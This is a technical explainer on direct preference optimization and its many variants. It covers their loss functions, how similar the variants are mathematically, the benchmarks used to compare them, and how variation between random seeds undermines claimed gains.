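# Drawing reliable conclusions from the many papers on variants of direct preference optimization

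## Preference optimization and its many variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and other researchers have since proposed dozens of variants. A variant changes the loss function (the quantity that training drives down) or the reference model (the frozen starting model, which DPO uses to discourage drift) and keeps the rest of the procedure. Most papers that propose a variant report that it beats the original.

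### From pairs of answers to a loss function

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then usually train it further on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, SFT uses only answers worth imitating and doesn't train the model against bad ones. Preference pairs, which mark one of two answers as better, can fill that gap if there is a way to turn that judgment into a change in the model's probabilities.

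The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adds two stages after SFT. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a numerical score. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

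Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model $\pi$ close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the SFT model:

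$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Without the penalty, training can produce useless answers that score well. Xiao and colleagues count four networks that must be loaded together (the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that PPO needs), and the results are sensitive to the settings.

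DPO starts from the same objective and does without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, works through the algebra line by line. It rests on the fact that, for any given reward, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

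$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,h(y) + \log Z(x)\,\big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The term $h(y)$ is a log-ratio. It is positive when the model gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a probability that depends on two log-ratios, both easy to compute. DPO trains the model, now written $\pi_\theta$, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimizing

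$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^{*}$.

### One pair in numbers

Whole answers have minuscule probabilities, so software works with their logarithms. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pair looks like this:

| Log-probability | Better answer | Worse answer |
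|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −105 |
| Model after some training | −118 | −113 |
| Log-ratio (trained minus reference) | +2 | −8 |

Before training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After training, the log-ratios differ by 10. With beta at 0.1, the value inside $\sigma$ is 1, the probability is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. With beta at 0.01, the same change in the model lowers the loss only to 0.644. The pair's effect on the next update also shrinks as training proceeds. With beta at 0.1, it is proportional to $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, compared with 0.5 at the start, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more.

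In the example, the worse answer is still more probable than the better one, at −113 against −118, because the reference model favoured it by 15 units and the loss measures only the change since then. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) centres its criticism of DPO on cases like this, where the reference model favours the worse answer and the trained model can reach a low loss while still favouring it. Such cases are common. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) examined training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its log-ratios, and in almost half of them the better answer had the lower average log-probability per token.

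The better answer also doesn't have to become more likely. Log-probabilities of −123 and −118 would give the same difference of 10 and the same loss, even though the better answer would be about twenty times less likely than at the start. Lambert shows a training run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the gap between the two answers widens while the log-probability of the better answer can drift down.

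DPO is also less closely tied to RLHF than its derivation suggests. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the last step of the derivation drops a constraint, so the DPO loss allows every solution that RLHF allows, plus others. The extra solutions do harm mainly when the preference pairs cover few of the answers a model might give.

### Sixty methods and counting

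Each of these weaknesses suggests a fix, and fixes are easy to try. The core of the DPO loss takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, lists published alternatives such as "hinge", "ipo", "exo_pair" and "nca_pair" as values of a single setting, so someone with a working DPO script can switch to one of them by changing one word.

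The many variants of DPO took time to appear. The original paper came out in May 2023, and people needed until about the autumn to find the right data and settings, which included surprisingly low learning rates, according to Lambert in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Then Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two openly released models trained with DPO, showed that the method worked. By October 2024, seventeen months after the original paper, the literature was large enough for Xiao and colleagues to write a survey. Another survey followed in March 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the field into four branches and names more than sixty methods in the branch on data alone.

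Sixty is too high a count of DPO variants from that branch, because some methods on the list filter the training pairs or correct wrong labels without changing the loss, and others have the model generate some of its own training data. Names are also a poor guide, since the survey covers two unrelated methods called CPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) counts more than twenty variants that target the loss function. One can safely say that the whole literature contains dozens of variants, but a more exact number would depend mostly on what counts as a variant.

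New variants appeared throughout 2026. In February, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) introduced two methods that use ratings as well as rankings, and reported better results than two recent rivals. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposed new losses in May. In September, *Suan* (2026) reworked DPO for safety training, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) introduced a method that accounts for how strongly annotators preferred one answer. In October, *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposed adjusting beta during training so that the influence of the preference pairs does not fade. In November, *PORT* (2026) introduced a method that reweights individual tokens.

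DPO is still used, though less for frontier models. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a close variant, and considers DPO a path to a solid model "but not to the best model".

### The standard experiment

Most of these papers share an experimental design that *SimPO* did much to establish. The original DPO experiments had used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues used two slightly larger models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and prepared each in two ways. In the "Base" set-up, they ran SFT on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers rated by a strong model. In the "Instruct" set-up, they started from the developers' finished chat model. They had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with a small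 ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as a pair.

They then tested the trained models on chat benchmarks in which another language model acts as judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, compares each answer with one of its own. The main metric is the length-controlled win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the new model's answer, adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical questions and compares the new model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The results go into a table with one row per method and the new method last. Meng and colleagues asked others to adopt the same settings to make comparisons fairer.

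SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. In the same comparison, Meng and colleagues tuned seven other methods alongside DPO, and only R-DPO exceeded DPO's length-controlled win rate in any set-up. They write that many variants show no advantage over standard DPO.

Two years later, SimPO had become a baseline for newer methods to beat. Qu and colleagues kept the UltraChat and UltraFeedback recipe, replaced Mistral with the newer Qwen3-8B, and compared their method with ten others. Their main table does not include Arena-Hard. Khorasani and colleagues changed more of the setup. They trained on HelpSteer, a dataset that records the strength of each preference, used a reward model as their main judge, and ran AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-controlled win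 rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Source | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B (Base) | 18.2 | 22.0 | 22.0 (SimPO) |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 19.2 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 16.8 | 22.1 |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.4 | 15.3 | 21.6 |

Scores from different rows cannot be compared directly because the models, data and judges differ. Within rows, SimPO's largest lead over DPO was 3.8 points, in the paper that introduced it. It led by half a point in a paper that used the same base model and datasets but introduced something else, and it trailed DPO in the remaining two rows.

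If nearly every paper reports beating DPO, the losses may really have improved, with each new one adding a few points. But a few points can also come from a lucky training run, more careful tuning of the new method than of the old, a poorly trained DPO baseline, or a benchmark that happens to suit the new method. They can certainly come from the data. When Meng and colleagues relabeled their Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a better reward model, DPO's win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2, nearly twice the 4.4 points by which SimPO had led it on the old labels. Lambert goes further and holds that the algorithm "matters far less than the base model and the data".

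### Seeds, spread and error

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training pairs. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different models with different scores.

The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from their average. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that five DPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a different seed, averaged 49.76% with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. A single run could easily have scored two points above or below that average.

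The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here that is 2.27 divided by the square root of five, or about one point. Extra runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. With plenty of data, it extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the interval has to extend 2.8 standard errors instead, which gives DPO a range of 46.9 to 52.6.

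The same arithmetic applies to test questions, where standard deviation and standard error are easy to confuse. Meng and colleagues report a "standard deviation" of 1.4 points for AlpacaEval win rates on Llama-3-Instruct. Judgements of single answers vary by tens of points, so a figure that small can only be a standard error. For Arena-Hard, they give 95% intervals. On Mistral-7B (Base), the intervals are clearly separated, at 9.4 to 11.7 for DPO and 15.1 to 18.0 for SimPO. On Llama-3-Instruct, they are 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO, and overlap for most of their length. Such intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling 500 questions, but not for variation between random seeds, which can change a score even when the questions stay the same.

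## How different the training objectives are

A lead of several points over DPO is easier to believe when the new method trains the model in a clearly different way. Many popular variants, however, have objectives similar to DPO's, and comparing the formulas shows fairly precisely how similar they are.

### Six variants in one notation

The log-ratios of the better and the worse answer are $h_w$ and $h_l$. Their difference, $\rho = h_w - h_l$, is the margin, which measures how far training has moved the model toward the better answer. In the earlier example the log-ratios were +2 and −8, so the margin was 10. Some methods leave out the reference model and use the trained model's own log-probabilities, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$. If the answers have $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, their average log-probabilities per token are $\bar\ell_w = \ell_w/n_w$ and $\bar\ell_l = \ell_l/n_l$. Finally, $\alpha$, $\gamma$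 and $\lambda$ are extra settings that the user must choose.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | None |
| IPO | $\big(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Fixed target for the margin |
| R-DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho+\alpha(n_w-n_l)\big)$ | Allowance for length |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)-\lambda\,\ell_w$ | No reference model; SFT term |
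| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma\big)$ | No reference model; per-token averages; target margin |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | No reference model; odds; SFT term |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta h_w-z)-\lambda_l\,\sigma(z-\beta h_l)$ | Separate terms for the two answers |

The formulas follow a table by Meng and colleagues, except that the plus sign before the last term of their KTO entry is changed to a minus. The plus sign would train the model to make bad answers more likely.

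IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the worry behind IPO is that this can let the model drift too far from the reference model and end up giving one answer every time. IPO sets a target margin of $1/(2\beta)$ for each pair and penalizes overshooting it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this target is relative to the reference model, so it has to be large enough to overcome any preference the reference model has for the worse answer. In the example, the reference model favoured the worse answer by 15. With beta at 0.1 the target is 5, so a model with an IPO loss of zero would still favour the worse answer by 10. Only a beta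 below about 0.033 would reverse the ranking.

R-DPO keeps DPO's loss and adds a term for length. When the better answer is also longer, the pair starts with a lower loss and pushes the model less, on the theory that length explains part of the preference. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) drops the reference model and adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which directly raises the log-probability of the better answer.

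Meng and colleagues give two reasons why SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over an answer's length. DPO's objective uses a reference model but generation does not, so DPO trains a different quantity from the one that generation depends on. Summed log-probabilities also fall as answers get longer, so when the better answer is longer, training has to inflate its probabilities to give it the higher total. When they removed the averaging, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

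ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) compares odds, with $o = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p = e^{\bar\ell}$ is a typical per-token probability. Its SFT term allows training to skip the separate SFT stage. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) compares each answer with a reference point $z$, which is beta times the model's current KL divergence from the reference model. Because the formula doesn't compare two answers with each other, KTO can learn from single answers labelled good or bad.

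### One margin, many curves

DPO and IPO both depend on the pair only through $\rho$. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds a family of losses on that observation. Guessing which of two answers an annotator preferred is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians have long had many loss functions for such problems. Any such function $f$ that slopes downward at zero gives a preference loss $f(\beta\rho)$. The logistic function gives DPO, and the squared function gives IPO. The hinge, a straight line that falls to zero and stays there, gives the core of an older method called SLiC. Tang and colleagues derived three new variants from other textbook functions, including the exponential loss of the AdaBoost algorithm.

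The unified form fits SLiC a little loosely. Liu and colleagues give the loss of SLiC-HF, the version of SLiC for human feedback, with an SFT term and no reference model. The unified form drops that term and adds a reference model.

Every margin starts at zero, and close to zero a Taylor expansion replaces any smooth curve with a parabola:

$$f(\beta\rho)\;\approx\; f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

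The constant has no effect on training. The middle term widens the margin, and the last one pulls the model back toward the reference model. All the smooth losses in the family therefore start with the same two forces, and differ only in the balance between them. For DPO, $f'(0)=-\tfrac12$ and $f''(0)=\tfrac14$. Completing the square gives

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{8}\,(\beta\rho-2)^2+\text{constant}$$

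which is a squared loss with a target margin of $2/\beta$. IPO's target is $1/(2\beta)$. So early in training, DPO behaves like IPO with a quarter of the beta, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

We can check this prediction against the settings that worked best in practice. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best beta for each method in six set-ups. IPO's best beta was below DPO's in all six, by factors between 2 and 10. The grids were coarse and the learning rates often differed too, so a closer match to the predicted factor of 4 would have been surprising.

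The parabola is still accurate even when $\beta\rho$ is 1, as in the example pair, where the DPO loss is 0.313 and the approximation is 0.318. When $\beta\rho$ is 3, the loss is only 0.049, but the approximation is back at 0.318 because the parabola has turned upward.

The slope of the loss at a given margin determines how strongly a preference pair affects the model's update. The table shows this slope, or gradient weight, as a share of its value at the start of training. IPO and the hinge loss both have a target margin of 10, which for IPO means a beta of 0.05.

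| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 5 | Margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| DPO, beta 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| IPO, beta 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matched settings, DPO at 0.2 and IPO at 0.05, give almost the same weight at a margin of 5. Switching from DPO to the matching IPO changes the weight there by 0.04, while doubling DPO's beta to 0.2 changes it by 0.22. At a margin of 20, the losses differ sharply. DPO still pushes the margin up slightly, the hinge loss no longer pushes it at all, and IPO pulls it back down as hard as it pushed it up at the start.

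Tang and colleagues showed the effect of these tails in a toy problem with three possible answers and perfectly consistent preferences. The logistic loss made the model choose the top answer every time, while the squared and hinge losses kept it closer to the reference model. Real preferences are rarely so consistent. In a summarization task with a large preference model as judge, all six losses reached similar peak win rates at similar distances from the starting model. The win rate peaked at a beta of about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others.

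The curves also share a limitation. Whichever one is used, the pull toward the reference model acts only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF acts on answers the model itself writes. Tang and colleagues found that small changes in the pull on dataset answers could come with much larger changes in the KL penalty.

### The reference model as a margin

SimPO looks further from DPO, since it has no reference model at all. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, found a halfway house. They divided DPO's log-ratios by the length of each answer and called the result LN-DPO. A log-ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the reference model's share can be moved into a term of its own:

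$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma_{\text{pair}}\big),\qquad \gamma_{\text{pair}}=\beta\big(\bar\ell^{\,\text{ref}}_w-\bar\ell^{\,\text{ref}}_l\big)$$

LN-DPO is SimPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair. (Ahrabian and colleagues print the margin without the factor beta, but the factor follows from the algebra.) Suppose the better answer in the example has 100 tokens and the worse one 80. The reference model's average log-probabilities per token are then −1.20 and −1.31, and with beta at 2 the pair gets a margin of 0.23. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues recommend a fixed margin between 0.5 and 1.5. LN-DPO sets a larger margin for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly than for those it ranks wrongly, which Ahrabian and colleagues think could make it less sensitive to wrong labels.

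The same step without the averaging turns DPO into CPO's preference term plus a margin for each pair. In all these logistic losses, the reference model contributes one fixed number per pair, computable before training starts.

That number still changes how training proceeds. DPO gives every pair the same initial weight, 0.5. With beta at 0.1, CPO's preference term gives the example pair a weight of 0.82, because the model starts out favouring the worse answer by 15. After the training shown in the example, DPO's weight has dropped to 0.27 and CPO's to 0.62. DPO's is lower because it depends on how much the model has improved on the pair since training began, while CPO's depends on the model's current ranking, which is still wrong. The Taylor argument doesn't account for this difference, because it requires all pairs to start at zero.

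### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues draw a different line through the field. They start from ORPO and a similar method called ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning). Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the typical per-token probabilities of the two answers. Leaving out the SFT terms, which are identical, ASFT's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

and ORPO's is

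$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}+\log\big[\,p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ happens. It can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and the ORPO loss is never larger than the ASFT loss. For the example pair, with probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.24, the ORPO loss is 0.55 and the ASFT loss is 1.46.

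A low ASFT loss therefore guarantees a low ORPO loss, but not the reverse. If $p_w$ were 0.1 and $p_l$ 0.001, the ORPO loss would be only 0.009, because the better answer is much more probable than the worse one. The ASFT loss would be 2.30, because the better answer still has a probability of only 0.1.

ORPO, DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise, which means they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. ASFT is pointwise, which means it pushes each answer up or down regardless of the other. Gorbatovski and colleagues also classify APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO as pointwise. KTO's formula is pointwise too, although they did not test it.

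Cal-DPO combines a term much like DPO's with a squared penalty that keeps the better answer's log-ratio near $+1/(2\beta)$ and the worse answer's near $-1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. The log-ratios of +2 and −8 in the example give a penalty of 18. If both answers lose another 5 units, the log-ratios become −3 and −13, and the penalty rises to 128, while the DPO loss stays at 0.313.

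Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses tend to score higher than pointwise ones on larger models, despite the extra control that pointwise losses give. They suspect that the cause is a bias attached to the prompt. All the answers to one prompt may score higher than all the answers to another, which doesn't help rank the answers to a given prompt. A pairwise loss is unaffected by this shift, while a pointwise loss uses part of the model's capacity to remove it. The difference should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and too little to remove the bias on a very hard one. Their evidence includes a toy network with one to eight hidden units. They leave open whether removing the bias is ever useful.

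### Equivalent on paper

In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) tried to answer the title question with an algorithm that either reduces a loss to a standard form or produces a concrete example of why it can't. Of 33 methods, 25 had a standard form, and there were 14 distinct forms among them. DPO shares its form with nine other methods, including SPPO, which was derived from game theory. KTO has no standard form, because two pairs for the same prompt can get different weights. *DPO Unchained* (2025) reaches a similar picture with a general construction that yields DPO, and that yields IPO or ORPO when one component is replaced.

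Gaikwad uses "equivalent" in a narrow sense, though. Two methods are equivalent if they would rank the same answers in the same order at their optimum. SimPO and ORPO are equivalent by this definition, although SimPO has a target margin and ORPO has an SFT term.

The class that contains DPO also contains cDPO, a variant for data in which some share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists the gradients of a dozen or so methods, and cDPO's is zero when $\sigma(\beta\rho)$ equals $1-\varepsilon$. With 10% wrong labels, cDPO stops raising $\beta\rho$ at 2.2 and lowers it if it goes higher, much as IPO does. DPO keeps raising it indefinitely on the same pair. Gaikwad states that equivalent methods can have different gradients and end up with different parameters. The equivalence result is therefore good evidence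 that a new derivation needn't mean a new objective, but weak evidence about what happens in a training run of fixed length.

### What near-identity predicts

If the analysis is right, swapping one curve for another in Tang's family should make little difference while $\beta\rho$ stays small, provided that each method gets a suitable beta. How small it stays depends on beta. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at a range of betas, and modelled training as stopping once a pair's push drops below some tolerance. With the tolerance estimated from those runs, $\beta\rho$ levels off at about 0.8 for a beta of 0.002 and at about 2.8 for a beta of 0.01, according to the formula. At 0.8, DPO and its squared approximation are nearly indistinguishable, but by 2.8 the squared loss would already be pushing $\beta\rho$ back down.

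Beta also changes the size of the training steps, so using the same beta for different methods is a poor basis for comparison. DPO's gradient contains beta as a factor. In Kruzhilov's runs, which used plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the smallest beta left the model almost where it started, although a small beta is supposed to allow more drift. The KL divergence was highest at a beta of 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and fell to 0.54 at a beta of 0.01. In the original form of IPO, a smaller beta makes the initial steps larger, because the initial gradient is proportional to $1/\beta$. The adaptive optimizers that most people use hide much of the effect of beta on step size, except at very small betas.

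Length normalization should matter more, because it changes how much each token counts. Under SimPO, each token in a 50-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in a 200-token answer, other things being equal. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the best runs of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. The average scores from a reward model were within 0.05 points of each other, but the answers differed in length, as the change in the loss would suggest. LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's were 23% shorter.

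The prediction of small effects agrees with *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which found that changing the loss has an effect of about one percentage point. It agrees less well with the paper that introduced SimPO, where IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3 points below DPO's on Mistral-7B (Base) and 6.5 points below on Mistral-7B (Instruct). Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same Mistral base model and the same two datasets, searched over beta and the learning rate, and found that IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of all eight methods. Both papers used the same formula for IPO, so most of that reversal must come from differences in training and testing.

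Small changes to a loss can still matter, because a slight difference in gradient acts at every step and long training takes the model into the region where the loss curves separate. For training on a single pair, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that an added SFT term makes a nonnegative contribution to the rate of change of the better answer's likelihood. This directly counters likelihood displacement, the drop in probability of both answers that DPO's loss permits. *KTO* (2024) argues more broadly that a loss has built-in biases that suit some settings and not others, and that no single loss is best everywhere.

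*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) poses the most direct challenge. It replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with a different measure of distance and derives a new loss, SquaredPO. Its theory covers only optimal solutions, and it gives a condition that a loss must meet to resist displacement but doesn't show that the condition is sufficient. In the experiments, SquaredPO reduced displacement and degraded substantially less than DPO when training went on too long. The usual results table would not have shown this difference, because SquaredPO was only competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

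## Variation between training runs

The five DPO runs described earlier differed only in their seeds, yet their scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If the true difference between two loss functions is about a point, comparing one run of each can easily put the worse one ahead. Attributing a gain to a new loss therefore requires knowing how much the score varies when only the seed changes.

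### What a seed changes

DPO starts from an already trained model, so full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, adds no weights that need random starting values. The seed then mainly sets the order of the training pairs. Many developers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices called adapters. Some of these matrices start with random values, which also depend on the seed. If the training data includes answers the model generates during training, the seed affects those answers too.

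Papers use the word "seed" for different things. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which introduces the DPO variant CU-DPO, the seed controls the shuffling of the data, the sampling order of the pairs and the initial weights of one small added layer. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), the DPO script used the same data order for every seed, while the SFT script reshuffled the data. On one model, the DPO runs varied less than the SFT runs, partly because their data order stayed the same. The three seeds in *dFlowGRPO* (2026) are evaluation seeds, which change only how an already trained model generates its answers, because repeating the training runs would have cost too much.

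Changing the data order produces a different model because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. The learning rate also usually changes during training, so a pair that comes early in one run and late in another has a different effect in each. Two runs may end with almost the same loss but slightly different probabilities. That slight difference can change one word in an answer, and every later word depends on that one.

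When a model is retrained with a different random seed, most of the changes in its individual answers cancel out in the total score. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language-understanding tests. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and two runs disagreed on an average of 21% of the questions.

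The score changes a lot when many answers shift in the same direction. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe a logic test with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Changing the seed cut one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but didn't affect its accuracy on the other two classes. They attribute the drop to a shift in the model's threshold between "true" and "unknown", and don't think its ability to reason changed.

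### Two sources of error in one score

A single score is the method's long-run average plus two errors, one from the seed and one from the test. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2,\qquad \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The second formula applies to a test of $n$ right-or-wrong questions on which the model scores $p$. Inconsistent verdicts from a judge model add to the evaluation noise.

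The five DPO runs were evaluated on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. At a score of 49.76%, the limited number of questions gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Combining this with the standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds gives a total standard error of 2.7 points. A 95% interval around a single run's score should therefore extend about 5.2 points to either side, but an interval based on the questions alone would extend only 2.7.

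Such intervals usually come from a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculates the score thousands of times. Every recalculation uses answers from the same trained model, so the intervals don't include seed variance. Khorasani and colleagues, who trained every model in their main results with seed 42, acknowledge this by describing their intervals as "conditional on the trained checkpoints". The uncertainties that Gorbatovski and colleagues report with their win rates appear to be of the same kind.

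In the GSM8K example, a test with ten times as many questions would reduce the total error only from 2.7 to 2.3 points. Averaging over more training runs reduces the seed error, but because every run is tested on the same questions, it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. Much of this error cancels out in a comparison of two methods, since both are tested on the same easy and hard questions.

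### Three runs of one recipe

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks trying to improve a model that reasons in Greek, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and no preference pairs. The starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. It scored 77.2 on their Greek test, and none of their fine-tuned versions beat that. They built five more training sets before they ran what they call "the experiment that should have come first", in which they trained one configuration three times with different seeds.

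| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they discarded five conclusions they had already written down. In a separate check, they compared training on the quarter of the reasoning examples they considered best with training on a random quarter. They had predicted that the selection would gain more than 2 points, but it gained half a point. One difference between recipes, of 6.9 points, did hold up even though it was also smaller than the range, because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

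A test of about this size has a sampling error of about ±3.4 points. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, which gives a 95% range of almost ±9 points. If the ±3.4 points is also a 95% range, the seed accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total variance.

These figures come from one configuration of one model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether seeds matter more in this type of model than in ordinary ones, since it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They also point out that two runs near 76 and one at 68.7 look more like an occasional failure than even scatter. Other properties varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

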